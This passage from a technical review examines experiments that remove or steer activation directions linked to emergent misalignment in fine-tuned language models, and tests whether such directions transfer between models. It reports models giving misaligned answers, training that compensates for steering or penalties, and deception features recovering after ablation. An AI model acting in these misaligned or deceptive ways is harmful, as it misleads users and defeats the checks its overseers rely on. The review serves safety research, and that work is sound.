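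Fixing the subspace first avoids circularity because no misaligned answer influenced it, and Nadaf could not choose whichever direction best separated good answers from bad ones. The subspace may still partly reflect differences in wording and length between the two system prompts. It also has a stylistic component, although about 82% of the part shared across domains lay outside a comparable subspace for writing style. The extraction shows that the model represents the description of the writer, but it doesn't show that this representation affects the model's behaviour.

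### Four interventions on the same subspace

The table shows how often the model gave misaligned answers under each intervention.

| Intervention | Without it | With it | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting the subspace out of the activations throughout fine-tuning | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Projecting it out at run time, after fine-tuning | 27.9% | 17.7% | 28.2% |
| Projecting it out of the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.7% | 26.6% | none |
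| Adding its leading direction to the original model | 0.0% | 45.4% | 0.0% |

In the first intervention, Nadaf removed the subspace on every training pass and then switched the projection off before evaluation. The 0.0% rate therefore reflects what the weights had learned rather than suppression by the projection as the model answered. Average coherence rose from 86 to 96, so the model wasn't producing nonsense. The rate stayed near zero after a second pass through the data (0.024%, against 25.3% when trained without the projection) and was zero when the training data was bad advice about extreme sports.

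The weight gradient tells training how to change each weight. Projecting the subspace out of it stops the updates from writing along the subspace, but doesn't keep the activations out. Suppose a matrix *W* writes into the residual stream, *x* is its input, and training adds an update Δ*W* that has no output along *d*. The matrix's output along *d* is then

d·(W + ΔW)x = d·Wx

Training elsewhere in the network can still change *x*, and the original *W* will then output a different amount of *d*. The null result therefore suggests that fine-tuning doesn't need to write along the subspace directly, which is compatible with the 0.0% from the first intervention. When Nadaf instead kept only the updates along the subspace, the model still gave misaligned answers 11.5% of the time.

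For the injection test, Nadaf added the leading direction to the original model at all three layers, measuring each dose as a fraction of an activation's typical length. Misalignment was 0.0% at a dose of 0.10, 5.6% at 0.20 and 45.4% at 0.30. At 0.30, 98% of answers were still coherent, but at 0.50 fewer than 5% were. Adding the direction clearly makes the original model more misaligned, as expected. But the 45.4% rate is higher than the fine-tuned model's, so the dose that produced it may also be larger than anything fine-tuning produces.

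Nadaf also compared three published fine-tunes of the same model, trained on medical, financial and sports advice. Their activations had shifted in similar directions, with a similarity index between the fine-tunes of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. Training on financial advice made the model favour misaligned answers to medical questions, and training on medical advice had a smaller effect on answers to financial questions. Researchers dispute whether such models share a single misalignment direction.

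### Forming a behaviour and expressing it

The run-time projection removed 36.0% of the misalignment (interval 16.6% to 51.9%), while the random projection slightly increased it. Nadaf concludes that the subspace is necessary for the misalignment to form but accounts for only about a third of its expression afterwards.

The run-time projection may also simply have been too weak, since it acted at only three layers. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, ablated a direction at run time in a Qwen2.5-32B model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Ablating it in one band of layers lowered misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, and ablating it at every layer lowered it to 3.1%, at some cost in coherence. A random direction left the rate near 22%. They built their direction from misaligned and aligned answers, so it lacks the protection of Nadaf's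 extraction. Still, the result suggests that the "third" depends on the procedure as well as the model. (Nadaf cites this experiment as a repeat of the training-time projection, but Drake and Eberstadt ablated a finished model.)

Ordinary self-ablation tests only the expression of a behaviour, so a direction may have been essential during training even if removing it afterwards has no effect. Preventing a behaviour by blocking a direction during training also doesn't show that a normally trained model would use that direction.

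### Other explanations for the zero

The most serious problem with the training-time result is that the narrow behaviour vanished too. Before the experiment, Nadaf required the model to keep giving bad financial advice at a rate within 5 percentage points of the ordinary fine-tune's, but the rate fell from 90.2% to zero. The projection may have prevented the model from learning much from the data, or from portraying any reckless character. Every evaluation took place with the projection off, so the model may also have learned the behaviour in a form that works only while the projection is on.

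The narrow measure cannot separate these explanations because it uses the same alignment score as the main result, so anything that makes answers generally safer will lower it. A model trained on harmless data kept its narrow behaviour under the projection, but the scoring guaranteed that result. Nadaf had a separate test of whether a model can portray a harmful character on request, but did not run it on this model.

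As mentioned earlier, the random control was also not matched for how heavily the model uses the subspace. At least one extracted direction carried 5% or more of an activation's typical size, which by a rough calculation is about five times what a random direction would carry. Nadaf repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds but used only one random subspace, so the comparison can't show how much results vary between random subspaces.

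A third concern is that the projection might have worked by disrupting the model's default assistant character, since the subspace overlaps with a direction associated with that character (average cosine similarity 0.565). Nadaf removed the assistant component from the subspace and repeated the experiment, and misalignment was again 0.0%. This result makes that explanation unlikely, but it doesn't address the loss of the narrow behaviour.

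Finally, the results come from one author and one model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and used sparse autoencoders to find features that misalignment fine-tuning had amplified, including some related to sarcasm and deception. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates. Features of this kind are therefore probably not peculiar to Nadaf's model. But steering a finished model gives little evidence about whether misalignment needs those features to form.

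### Projecting out and steering away

Drake and Eberstadt came closer to repeating the training-time result. They used LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code while projecting out a single direction, then evaluated the model without the projection. Misalignment was 1.6%, compared with 4.75% after ordinary fine-tuning and 4.4% with a random direction projected out.

They report that the model kept the narrow skill, writing insecure code at a rate of 8.0%, compared with 10.4% for the random control. Both rates are well below the roughly 28% they give elsewhere for ordinary fine-tuning, so if the measure is the same, projecting out even a random direction may have impaired the skill. Still, the two projected models had similar rates, which makes it less likely that misalignment fell just because the model had learned less. The experiment used one seed and a model from the same family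 as Nadaf's.

In another experiment, Drake and Eberstadt subtracted a fixed multiple of the direction from the activations, instead of projecting it out, while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. This had the opposite result, with misalignment rising from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three seeds. Subtracting random directions of the same size gave 15.5–19.4%. They think that training compensated by strengthening the direction.

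This can happen with steering but not with projection. Suppose the training loss is lowest when the coordinate along the direction is 3. If the researcher subtracts 4 on every pass, the weights must produce 7 to reach 3, and the coordinate will be 7 once the steering stops. Projection sets the coordinate to 0 whatever the weights produce, so producing a larger value does not lower the loss. Pushing the model away from a direction during training is therefore a different experiment from removing the direction.

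Based on the reversal, Drake and Eberstadt expect removal to work when the direction is a shortcut for learning a covert task, such as writing insecure code, and warn that it can backfire when the training data is openly harmful. However, Nadaf trained on openly harmful advice, and the projection did not backfire. The type of intervention may matter more than the type of data, but the studies also differ in model size and fine-tuning method.

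Softer constraints, such as penalties, can also fail during training. Nadaf cites work by Chen and colleagues in which a penalty on movement along a trait's direction failed because the model learned to represent the trait along other directions. In work by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, a penalty on misalignment features stopped working during a second pass through the data. Nadaf's projection did not fail in that way, at least over two passes.

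### Concept ablation fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues introduced projection during training in 2025 and called it concept ablation fine-tuning. They find candidate directions by comparing the original model with a version that fine-tuning has made misaligned, using either a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis, which picks out the directions of greatest variation. People then inspect the candidates and choose those that look related to the unwanted behaviour. The researchers fine-tune again with the chosen directions projected out and evaluate the result without the projection.

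According to Drake and Eberstadt, the method reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter model from a second family, Mistral. However, the method takes its directions from a model that is already misaligned, so they may include incidental features of that model. Extracting the subspace before the model becomes misaligned avoids this problem.

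The human selection step matters for interpreting the result. Nadaf notes that projecting out the leading principal components without selecting among them also removed the misalignment but destroyed performance on the intended task. Nadaf's own result, in which both behaviours disappeared, could be similar.

### Editing the weights

To stop a matrix *W* from writing along a unit vector *d*, a researcher can replace it with

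W' = W − d(dᵀW)

Removing a direction *d* from a weight matrix subtracts the part of the matrix's output that lies along *d*. Editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream in this way, including the token embedding matrix, has the same effect as ablating *d* everywhere at run time. Nadaf edited only six matrices, two at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. The model has two such matrices in each of its 48 layers, so the other 90 could still write along the subspace.

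Nadaf then ran a reconstitution test, which measures how easily a researcher can bring a behaviour back after an edit. If the edit has removed something the behaviour needs, bringing it back should take a larger injection than in the unedited model. Nadaf injected the leading direction into both models at increasing doses and measured the log-probability of misaligned answers minus that of aligned ones. The lowest dose that raised this margin by a preset amount was 0.15 in both models. The margin then rose about 1.2 times as steeply in the edited model as in the unedited one, while a random direction had almost no effect. When Nadaf repeated the extraction on the edited model, about 97% of the new subspace lay inside the one the edit was meant to clear.

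Nadaf interprets this as suppression of the disposition rather than removal, and describes the subspace as having "re-formed". Both claims go beyond the evidence. Nadaf had edited the original model, which had no emergent misalignment to remove, and generated no answers in the test. An injection adds the direction directly to the residual stream, bypassing the edited matrices, and the later layers that respond to it were mostly unchanged. The equal doses are therefore expected. The 97% figure has no matched control, and the subspace probably never left the activations, because 90 matrices could still write along it. The test could be more informative on a misaligned model that appears to have been repaired.

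Another of Nadaf's edits did use misaligned models, the three published fine-tunes, and deleted the part of each weight change that wrote along the subspace. Fine-tuning had raised the margin by about 30 nats (units of natural-log probability), and the deletion lowered it by only 0.03 to 0.15 nats. This small effect is unsurprising, because the deleted part made up about 0.3% of the weight change. Like the gradient experiment, it suggests that fine-tuning can affect activations along the subspace while writing very little along it directly.

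These failures don't rule out other weight edits. Nadaf also used the weight changes in the published fine-tunes to build a different subspace, and prevented a new fine-tune from writing into it. The margin fell by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random subspace. But there was also a drop, from 9.3 nats to 3.5, in the model's preference for in-character answers when asked to portray a harmful character. Nadaf did not try deleting this subspace from a finished model.

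### Retraining after ablation

A behaviour can also return because the model learns it again. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tested this for deception in DistilGPT-2, which has 82 million parameters. In each of ten cycles, Kapelko used sparse autoencoders to find features that were more active on false statements than on true ones, deleted up to 50 of them, and then fine-tuned the model on false statements for five epochs.

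Kapelko measured deception with a score that compared a feature's highest activation on false statements with its average activation on true ones. The score fell sharply after each deletion but recovered during fine-tuning, with no lasting decline over the ten cycles. The model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text rose from about 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with general language ability.

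The experiment doesn't establish either point. The score measures activations, not whether the model gives false answers, and deleting the highest-scoring features lowers it almost automatically. Most of the rise in perplexity came during fine-tuning, which can damage a small model without any ablation. Kapelko acknowledges that the study needed a control with random features deleted. A run with fine-tuning but no deletions would also have helped.

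The recovery also doesn't show whether any of the original mechanism survived the deletions, because training on false statements could teach the model to produce them from scratch. A researcher could test this by comparing how quickly an ablated model relearns a behaviour with how quickly a similar model learns it for the first time. Faster relearning would suggest that the ablation had left something useful behind.

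## What a transfer test asks that self-ablation does not

Unlike self-ablation, a transfer test also checks whether a direction found in one model has a counterpart in another. This extra check prevents some mistakes but makes others possible. Nadaf's run-time projection was already a simple transfer test, because Nadaf took the subspace from the original model and removed it from a fine-tuned version.

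### The transfer argument

Suppose a researcher extracts a refusal direction from a donor model and ablates it in a target model, and the target stops refusing. The researcher needs four premises to conclude that the target's refusals depend on the concept.

1. The direction picks out the concept in the donor.
2. The two activation spaces correspond, so the direction (translated if necessary) lands on the target's version of the concept.
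3. The effect in the target is specific to that direction.
4. The behaviour that changes in the target is the same one that the researcher linked to the direction in the donor.

The fourth premise can fail even when both models have a behaviour called refusal. The donor's direction might come from refusals of harmful requests, while ablating it in the target mostly stops the model from declining requests that lack necessary information. A count of all refusals would fall whichever kind of refusal the ablation reduced.

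As in self-ablation, the target also has to process the altered activations normally. This is harder to guarantee with a borrowed direction. A typical coordinate along that direction might be 3 in the donor and 40 in the target, so a researcher who uses mean ablation should calculate the mean from the target's own activations.

If the premises hold, a successful transfer shows that the target uses the direction, but not that the donor does. The first premise requires only that the donor represent the concept. For example, a donor might distinguish harmful requests from ordinary ones and answer both. Its harmfulness direction could still match one that the target uses to decide whether to refuse. The transfer would then succeed, even though ablating the direction in the donor would change nothing. To show that the donor uses the direction, the researcher has to run self-ablation on the donor.

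A successful transfer doesn't show that the two models learned the direction independently. If both were fine-tuned from the same base model, they may have inherited the direction from it.

A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one. The borrowed direction may not match the target model's own direction for the concept, the target may have a second copy of the concept, or its later layers may have compensated for the ablation. Before interpreting a failure, a researcher should check that ablating the target's own direction changes the behaviour, because if it doesn't, a borrowed direction that matched it would fail too.

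### Why use a direction from another model?

The main advantage of a donor direction is that the researcher can choose it before examining the target, so it cannot fit noise in the target.

The sampling error in an estimated concept direction can be large. Suppose activations have 4,096 uncorrelated entries, each with a variance of 1 within each class, and the direction is the difference in means between 100 examples of each class. The squared length of the sampling error is then about 4,096 × 2/100, or 82, so its length is about 9. If the true difference between the classes also has length 9, the estimated direction has a cosine similarity of only about 0.7 with the true one. The sampling error also appears to separate the classes in the examples used to compute the direction, and ablating the direction removes that accidental separation.

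Testing on new prompts solves this problem without a second model, but it doesn't rule out directions that depend on a peculiarity of the target's weights. For instance, the direction that Makelov and colleagues trained in GPT-2 worked through a pathway that the model appeared not to use. A researcher who tries many layers and keeps the one with the largest effect can select such a direction by accident. A direction fixed in the donor can't have been fitted to the target's peculiarities.

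A researcher can easily lose this protection by choosing the target layer for its effect on behaviour, or by fitting the alignment map to examples labelled for the concept. Either choice brings information about the target back into the procedure. Sadeghi and Becker avoid the second problem by fitting their map on neutral text without concept labels.

The donor's direction contains sampling noise too. If the two models process different examples, that noise should have no systematic relation to the target's behaviour, so it will usually weaken the transfer. If they process the same examples, an accidental imbalance, such as more medical questions in one class, can affect both models in the same way.

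### A twin with shuffled coordinates

To see why the activation spaces have to correspond, suppose we copy a model and shuffle the entries of the copy's residual stream. We shuffle its weights to match, so each layer still reads the correct entries. The copy computes the same function as the original and uses the same concepts in the same way.

Suppose the original model stores its refusal signal in the first of three entries, and the twin stores it in the third. On some request, the original's activation is (5, 2, 1) and the twin's is (2, 1, 5). Ablating the original's direction, (1, 0, 0), in the twin gives (0, 1, 5), which deletes something unrelated and leaves the refusal signal intact. Direct transfer fails even though the two models differ only in the order of their entries.

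The correct map repairs the test completely. If *P* is the shuffle, the twin's activation is *Ph* and the counterpart of *d* is *Pd*. Shuffling two vectors in the same way does not change their dot product, so

Ph − (Ph·Pd)Pd = P(h − (h·d)d)

Ablating the mapped direction in the twin therefore gives a shuffled version of the original's ablated activation, and the two models produce the same output.

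Such twins are easy to build. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, shuffled the coordinates of seven models and, in five of them, also reversed the signs of randomly chosen coordinates. The models' logits changed by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. Sweeney also moved a LoRA adapter, which had raised a Qwen model's accuracy on sentiment classification from 52.5% to 94.5%, into a twin of that model. The twin's accuracy was 62.2% when the adapter was copied unchanged and 94.4% when it was mapped to the twin's coordinates. When the mapping used the right shuffle but the wrong signs, accuracy was 52.3%, no better than with no adapter. The experiment moved weights instead of deleting a direction, but both require the same mapping between the models' coordinates.

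*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out that, after some rewriting of the normalisation steps, a transformer's residual stream can be rotated in any way, not just shuffled or sign-flipped, without changing what the model computes. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that the order of the neurons inside a hidden layer is arbitrary.

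Comparing two models' outputs cannot reveal the right map, because all twins of a model give the same outputs but each needs a different map. Sweeney proves a formal version of this. Finding the right map requires other information, such as the models' activations on the same text or a record of their shared training history.

Separately trained models show a similar failure without any deliberate shuffling. In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) trained one-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 113, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. Removing a model's own eight-dimensional answer subspace just before the output reduced its accuracy by 99.2 percentage points. Removing the corresponding subspace found in a separately initialised model, which solved the same task almost perfectly, reduced accuracy by 0.1 points, the same as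 removing a random subspace. They did not fit a map between the models, so the result does not show whether a translated subspace would have had a larger effect.

### How much a partly matching direction removes

Most real cases lie between a perfect match and no match, and a short derivation shows what to expect from them. It assumes that the researcher ablates at one layer, that the target's behaviour depends only on the coordinate along a unit vector *u* at that layer, and that later layers read this coordinate linearly and don't restore what the ablation removed.

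Let *v* be the donor's direction, already mapped into the target's space, and let *c* be its cosine similarity with *u*. Then

v = cu + √(1 − c²) w

where *w* is a unit vector perpendicular to *u* in the plane that contains *u* and *v*. Let *a* be the activation's coordinate along *u* and *b* its coordinate along *w*. The activation's coordinate along *v* is

h·v = ca + √(1 − c²) b

Ablation subtracts (*h*·*v*)*v*, whose coordinate along *u* is *c*(*h*·*v*). The coordinate that the target uses therefore becomes

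a' = a − c(h·v) = (1 − c²)a − c√(1 − c²) b

The table gives some values for *a* = 1.

| Cosine *c* | Coordinate *b* | Coordinate along *u* after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 0.04 | 0 | 0.9984 |
| 0.3 | −10 | 3.77 |
| 0.3 | 10 | −1.95 |

When *b* is 0, a cosine of 0.8 still leaves 36% of the coordinate in place. A cosine of 0.04, which two random directions could easily have in a space of several hundred dimensions, leaves 99.84%. A borrowed direction can therefore be far more similar to the target's direction than chance would predict and still remove very little of the coordinate.

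When *b* is large in magnitude, ablating the donor's direction can strengthen or weaken the signal that the target uses. With *c* = 0.3 and *b* = −10, ablation raises the coordinate along *u* from 1 to about 3.77. The activation's coordinate along *v* is about −9.2, and ablation brings it to zero by adding a positive multiple of *v*, which points partly along *u*. In general, for a positive *c*, the signal rises whenever the activation's coordinate along *v* is negative. If the signal promotes refusal, the target may then refuse more often, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the concept works in reverse in the target.

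Mean ablation helps if *b* is about the same on every prompt, because it then moves the coordinate along *u* only slightly, toward its average, and avoids the large shift. It doesn't help if *b* varies from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to the concept. Suppose *a* and *b* are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 1 and 10. At *c* = 0.3, ablation shrinks the useful variation from 1 to 0.91 but adds unrelated variation with a standard deviation of about 2.9. Later layers then receive more noise than signal, so the behaviour could become erratic even though the target has lost little of the concept.

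For this reason, interpreting a transfer result requires more than the cosine between the donor's direction and the target's own direction. A researcher should also measure how the target's activations vary along the donor's direction, and check how ablation changes the coordinate along the target's own direction.

### A direction the target needs for other things

Suppose the donor's refusal direction is perpendicular to the one the target uses for refusal (*c* = 0) but lies along the axis where the target's activations vary most. By the formula, ablating the donor's direction doesn't change the target's refusal coordinate. Refusals may still disappear, because the target has lost information it needs to write coherent text.

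As in self-ablation, a random direction is too weak a control to expose this mistake. Researchers need a control direction that carries as much of the target's variation as the borrowed direction does. They can also take a direction for an unrelated concept from the same donor, send it through the same map and ablate it in the target. This second control matters because a fitted map may send many donor directions toward the target's most variable axes.

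*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) subtracts a fixed multiple of a direction instead of ablating it, and sets a fairly strict rule for specificity. A random direction, a perpendicular one, and one from the wrong layer or the wrong source model must each produce less than half of the real direction's effect. The rule matches these substitutes to the real direction by length, which suits steering better than ablation.

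In Riemenschneider and Frank's experiment, some models learned to find the larger of two numbers as well as to add. Removing another model's answer subspace from these models reduced their accuracy on addition by 22.9 points, which would have looked like partial transfer without a random control. Removing random subspaces of the same size reduced it by 23.4 points, so the drop reflected general damage rather than a specific effect of the answer subspace.

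### A direction that mixes the concept with answer format

A transfer can also succeed for the wrong reason when the donor's direction contains something besides the concept. Suppose both models usually refuse in one short paragraph and comply with a numbered list. A difference in means between refused and answered requests will then combine harmfulness with answer format. Let *k* be a unit direction for harmfulness and *f* a perpendicular one for the short-paragraph format, and suppose that in both models the extracted direction is

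v = 0.6k + 0.8f

Suppose also that the target's refusals depend only on the format coordinate, perhaps because a model that has begun to plan a short paragraph tends to refuse. On a harmful request, both coordinates are 1. The coordinate along *v* is 1.4, so ablation leaves 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 along *k* and 1 − 1.12 = −0.12 along *f*. The target stops refusing because it has lost the format signal. Its text remains coherent, and ablating random directions has no effect, so the researcher wrongly concludes that the target uses harmfulness to decide when to refuse.

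If the donor works the same way, self-ablation in the donor supports the same false conclusion. Adding a third or fourth model wouldn't help if they all learned the same association. Transfer reduces the influence of one model's peculiarities, but it doesn't remove a bias that several models share or that the researcher's examples introduce.

The researcher can separate the two explanations by ablating *k* and *f* individually in the target. Ablating *k* alone would leave refusals unchanged in this example. The researcher can also build the direction from examples in which refusals and answers have the same format.

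*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a real direction with a similar ambiguity. Its experiments added a vector built to favour correct answers over wrong ones in a Gemma model. The vector favoured the correct answer when that answer already had more probability, but favoured the wrong answer when the wrong one had more. It seems to have strengthened whichever answer was already more probable. These were steering experiments within one model, but a researcher who transferred such a vector as a "correctness direction" could mislabel it in the target model too.

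### A shared axis with different meanings

Even if the direction is free of such mixtures, ablation cannot show that its values mean the same thing in both models. Ablation ignores a direction's sign, so if harmful requests have high coordinates in the donor and low ones in the target, removing the direction will delete the distinction in both. Adding the donor's direction to the target would reveal the reversal by pushing the behaviour the wrong way.

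When a subspace has more than one dimension, two languages can share it but use different directions within it for the same meaning. Riemenschneider and Frank's models learned addition in two artificial "languages" that had separate symbols for the same 113 numbers. In models trained only on addition, the answer subspaces for the two languages overlapped almost completely (0.944, where 1 means identical), and removing the subspace found in one language reduced accuracy in the other by 98.9 percentage points. But the directions for the same number in the two languages had an average cosine similarity of 0.015. Reading one language's answers with the other's symbols gave an accuracy of 1.1%, close to the 0.9% expected by chance.

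Both languages therefore depended on the same subspace but arranged the numbers differently within it. This transfer was between languages inside one model, not between two models, but the same limitation applies. Swapping values between inputs can distinguish one arrangement from another, but a successful deletion of the whole subspace can't, because it removes every arrangement at once.

### Three meanings of "shared structure"

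Researchers often describe a successful transfer as evidence that the models share structure. This can mean that the models have a common ancestor, that they converged on similar structure during training, or that the researcher fitted a mapping between them, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

Models with a common ancestor inherit structure from the same earlier model. Fine-tuning usually changes weights much less than the original training did, so two descendants of a base model often keep its coordinate system. In Sweeney's comparisons, 96.2–100% of residual-stream coordinates in a descendant still matched the same coordinate in its base model or a close relative. The share was 0.2% between a distilled DeepSeek model, which descends from Qwen2.5, and a model from the earlier Qwen2 generation. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Shared Global and Local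 Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, that the relative positions of tokens are nearly identical in Llama 3 models and their instruction-tuned versions. When a direction transfers between relatives without a map, fine-tuning has probably preserved it, so the transfer is not evidence that another training run would produce the same direction.

Convergence means that models trained separately arrive at similar structure because their data or tasks favour it. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a broad version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks trained with different data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A convincing test needs models with separate initialisations and ideally separate data. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compares models trained only on English, French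 or Chinese, and reports an average correlation of 0.115 between their representations of words, which indicates some common structure, but not much.

Models can converge without using the same coordinates. Riemenschneider and Frank's separately trained models all learned addition with the same general kind of mechanism, based on periodic patterns, but their answer subspaces overlapped no more than random ones. A direct transfer test would have missed what the models had in common. To detect convergence, researchers therefore have to compare relations that don't depend on coordinates, such as which words lie close together, or fit a map between the models' coordinates.

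A fitted correspondence is a map that carries one model's activations to another's well enough for some purpose. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposes that models with the same tokenizer and training data are related by an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. A good map could result from ancestry or from convergence, so finding one doesn't show which explains the similarity.

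A flexible map can also fit when the donor's and target's activations are unrelated. If the donor's activations have 4,096 entries, the map has 4,096 weights and a constant for each entry of the target's. With no more than 4,097 tokens of training text, it can usually reproduce the target's activations exactly, even if the tokens are paired at random. Researchers should therefore check the map on new text. A good fit is stronger evidence when the map is more restricted. A rotation, for example, must preserve all lengths and angles. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports that rotations were enough to carry sparse-autoencoder features between separately trained versions of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, although larger models may behave differently.

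Bello and colleagues note that more than one map may fit. The fitting text determines where the map sends a direction only if the donor's activations vary along that direction. Neutral text keeps concept labels out of the fit, but if it contains no harmful requests, the donor's activations may barely vary along its harmfulness direction. Two maps could then fit the text equally well but send that direction to different places in the target.

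Features that are active on the same text in different models may still do different things. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one feature dictionary for several language models, tests this by adding the same feature in each model and comparing the 30 tokens whose logits rise most. Some features promoted related words in different languages, such as geological terms in English in Gemma and in Chinese in Qwen. Features for word fragments promoted unrelated tokens in every model, so being active on the same text did not guarantee a meaningful common effect.

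## Transfer among fine-tunes of one base model

Fine-tunes of one base model are the easiest case for a transfer test, because a researcher can usually take a direction from one and delete it from another without fitting a map. Every fine-tune starts from the base model's weights, where the matrices that read the residual stream and those that write to it already use the same coordinates. To swap two coordinates, training would have to change the matching rows and columns of all those matrices together. Changing only some of them would damage the model, so training is unlikely to start a swap. LoRA makes a swap even less likely because it leaves the original matrices in place, and Drake and Eberstadt note that their adapters preserve the base model's coordinates. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, but Sweeney found that nearly all coordinates still matched between closely related models.

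In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The experimenters then steered the fine-tuned model with an honesty vector from the original model, without using a map between the two models' activations. Two versions of the method lowered the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%, and both raised the model's score on an honesty benchmark above the original model's. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction is a little too strong, because a vector that only partly overlaps with the fine-tuned model's own honesty direction could have the same effect if applied strongly enough.

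Fine-tunes of one base model share coordinates, so their directions can be meaningfully compared, but two fine-tunes could still produce the same behaviour along different directions. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in emergent misalignment.

### Evidence for a common direction

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, argued that different misaligned fine-tunes converge on similar representations of misalignment. They worked with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and their main donor was a version trained on bad medical advice with only nine LoRA adapters, each of rank 1. For an input *x*, a rank-1 adapter adds

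(a·x)b

to the output of a matrix, where *a* and *b* are vectors learned in training. The adapter always writes along *b*, and *a* determines how strongly it writes at each token.

The misalignment direction at each layer was the difference between a model's mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers, averaged over the answer tokens. A judge model classified the answers by alignment and coherence, as in the emergent-misalignment experiments described earlier.

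Without ablation, 11.25% of the donor's answers were misaligned. Removing each layer's own direction at that layer lowered the rate to 0%, and removing a single direction from all layers lowered it to 1%. Removing a single donor direction from a different fine-tune, trained with 336 adapters on reckless advice about extreme sports, lowered that model's rate from 20.2% to 4.5%.

Ablating the medical direction therefore eliminated about 78% of the sports model's misalignment, compared with about 91% of the donor's. The gap doesn't measure how well the medical direction matched the sports model's own, because ablating the sports model's own direction might also have left some misalignment. The transfer is still substantial, and it worked even though the two models differed in training data and number of adapters.

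### Different directions with similar effects

The same study found that a single rank-1 adapter was enough to cause emergent misalignment. The adapter's *b* vector is in effect a steering vector learned during training, but its cosine similarity with the difference-in-means direction at the same layer was only 0.04. By the overlap formula, ablating one should leave the other almost intact.

Even so, the two vectors had related effects. Soligo and colleagues projected the difference-in-means direction out of *b*, which shortened *b* by less than 0.1% but reduced misalignment by 30%. Projecting the direction out of the residual stream at the same layer reduced misalignment by 76%, and doing so at every layer reduced it by 98%. When they added each vector separately to the original model, the resulting changes in later activations had a cosine similarity of 0.42, well above that for random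 vectors.

They suggest two explanations. Both vectors may contain the same relevant component along with a lot of noise, or the vectors may be different directions that later layers convert into similar changes. The 30% drop fits the first explanation and the 0.42 fits the second, so both could be partly right.

The difference between 30% and 76% is also informative. This model had one adapter, at layer 24, so everything before that layer was identical to the base model. If removing the direction from the stream does much more than removing it from the adapter, then much of the ablated component probably came from the base model's own processing of the text. (Some of the extra drop could instead be damage from the ablation.)

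The main lesson for the later dispute is that a low cosine similarity between two directions is weak evidence that they work through different mechanisms. Soligo and colleagues did not claim that misalignment is only a single direction. In the nine-adapter model, six adapters contributed to general misalignment and two specialised in misaligned medical answers.

### The Olmo experiment

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea of a general misalignment direction in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They used full fine-tuning on several datasets, including ones for advice, chat and code completion. One chat dataset contained only harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They then extracted a difference-in-means direction from each model and compared directions between fine-tunes of the same base model.

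| Base model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
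| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, the same content as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice, aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The Olmo model fine-tuned on bad medical advice had a misalignment rate of 4.48% without ablation and 1.30% with its own direction ablated. With the insecure-code model's direction ablated instead, the rate rose to 15.28%. Both models were fine-tuned from the same base, so mismatched coordinates are unlikely to explain the increase.

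The experiment is limited, given how much the argument depends on it. Li and colleagues report one donor, one target and one layer label, with no random direction, confidence interval, sample size or coherence rate. They also don't report the effect of ablating the insecure-code direction in its own model. Without that result, we don't know whether the direction plays any role in the donor's misalignment, which is the first premise of the transfer argument. Transferring the financial direction to the medical model would have been a useful positive control, since the cosine similarity of 0.77 suggests it should work.

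The sample size can be guessed from the percentages, which equal 3 out of 67, 1 out of 77 and 11 out of 72 to two decimal places. Fractions like these would result from asking eight questions ten times each and leaving out incoherent answers, though larger samples could give the same percentages. If this guess is right, self-ablation changed the count by only two answers, and the rise after donor ablation is of borderline significance (p is about 0.05 on Fisher's exact test). With 240 answers per condition, the rise would be about four standard errors and hard to dismiss, provided that answers to the same question were roughly independent.

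### Why misalignment might rise

Even if the rise is real, the negative cosine similarity does not explain it by itself. Ablating a direction that points away from misalignment has the same effect as ablating its opposite, which points toward misalignment.

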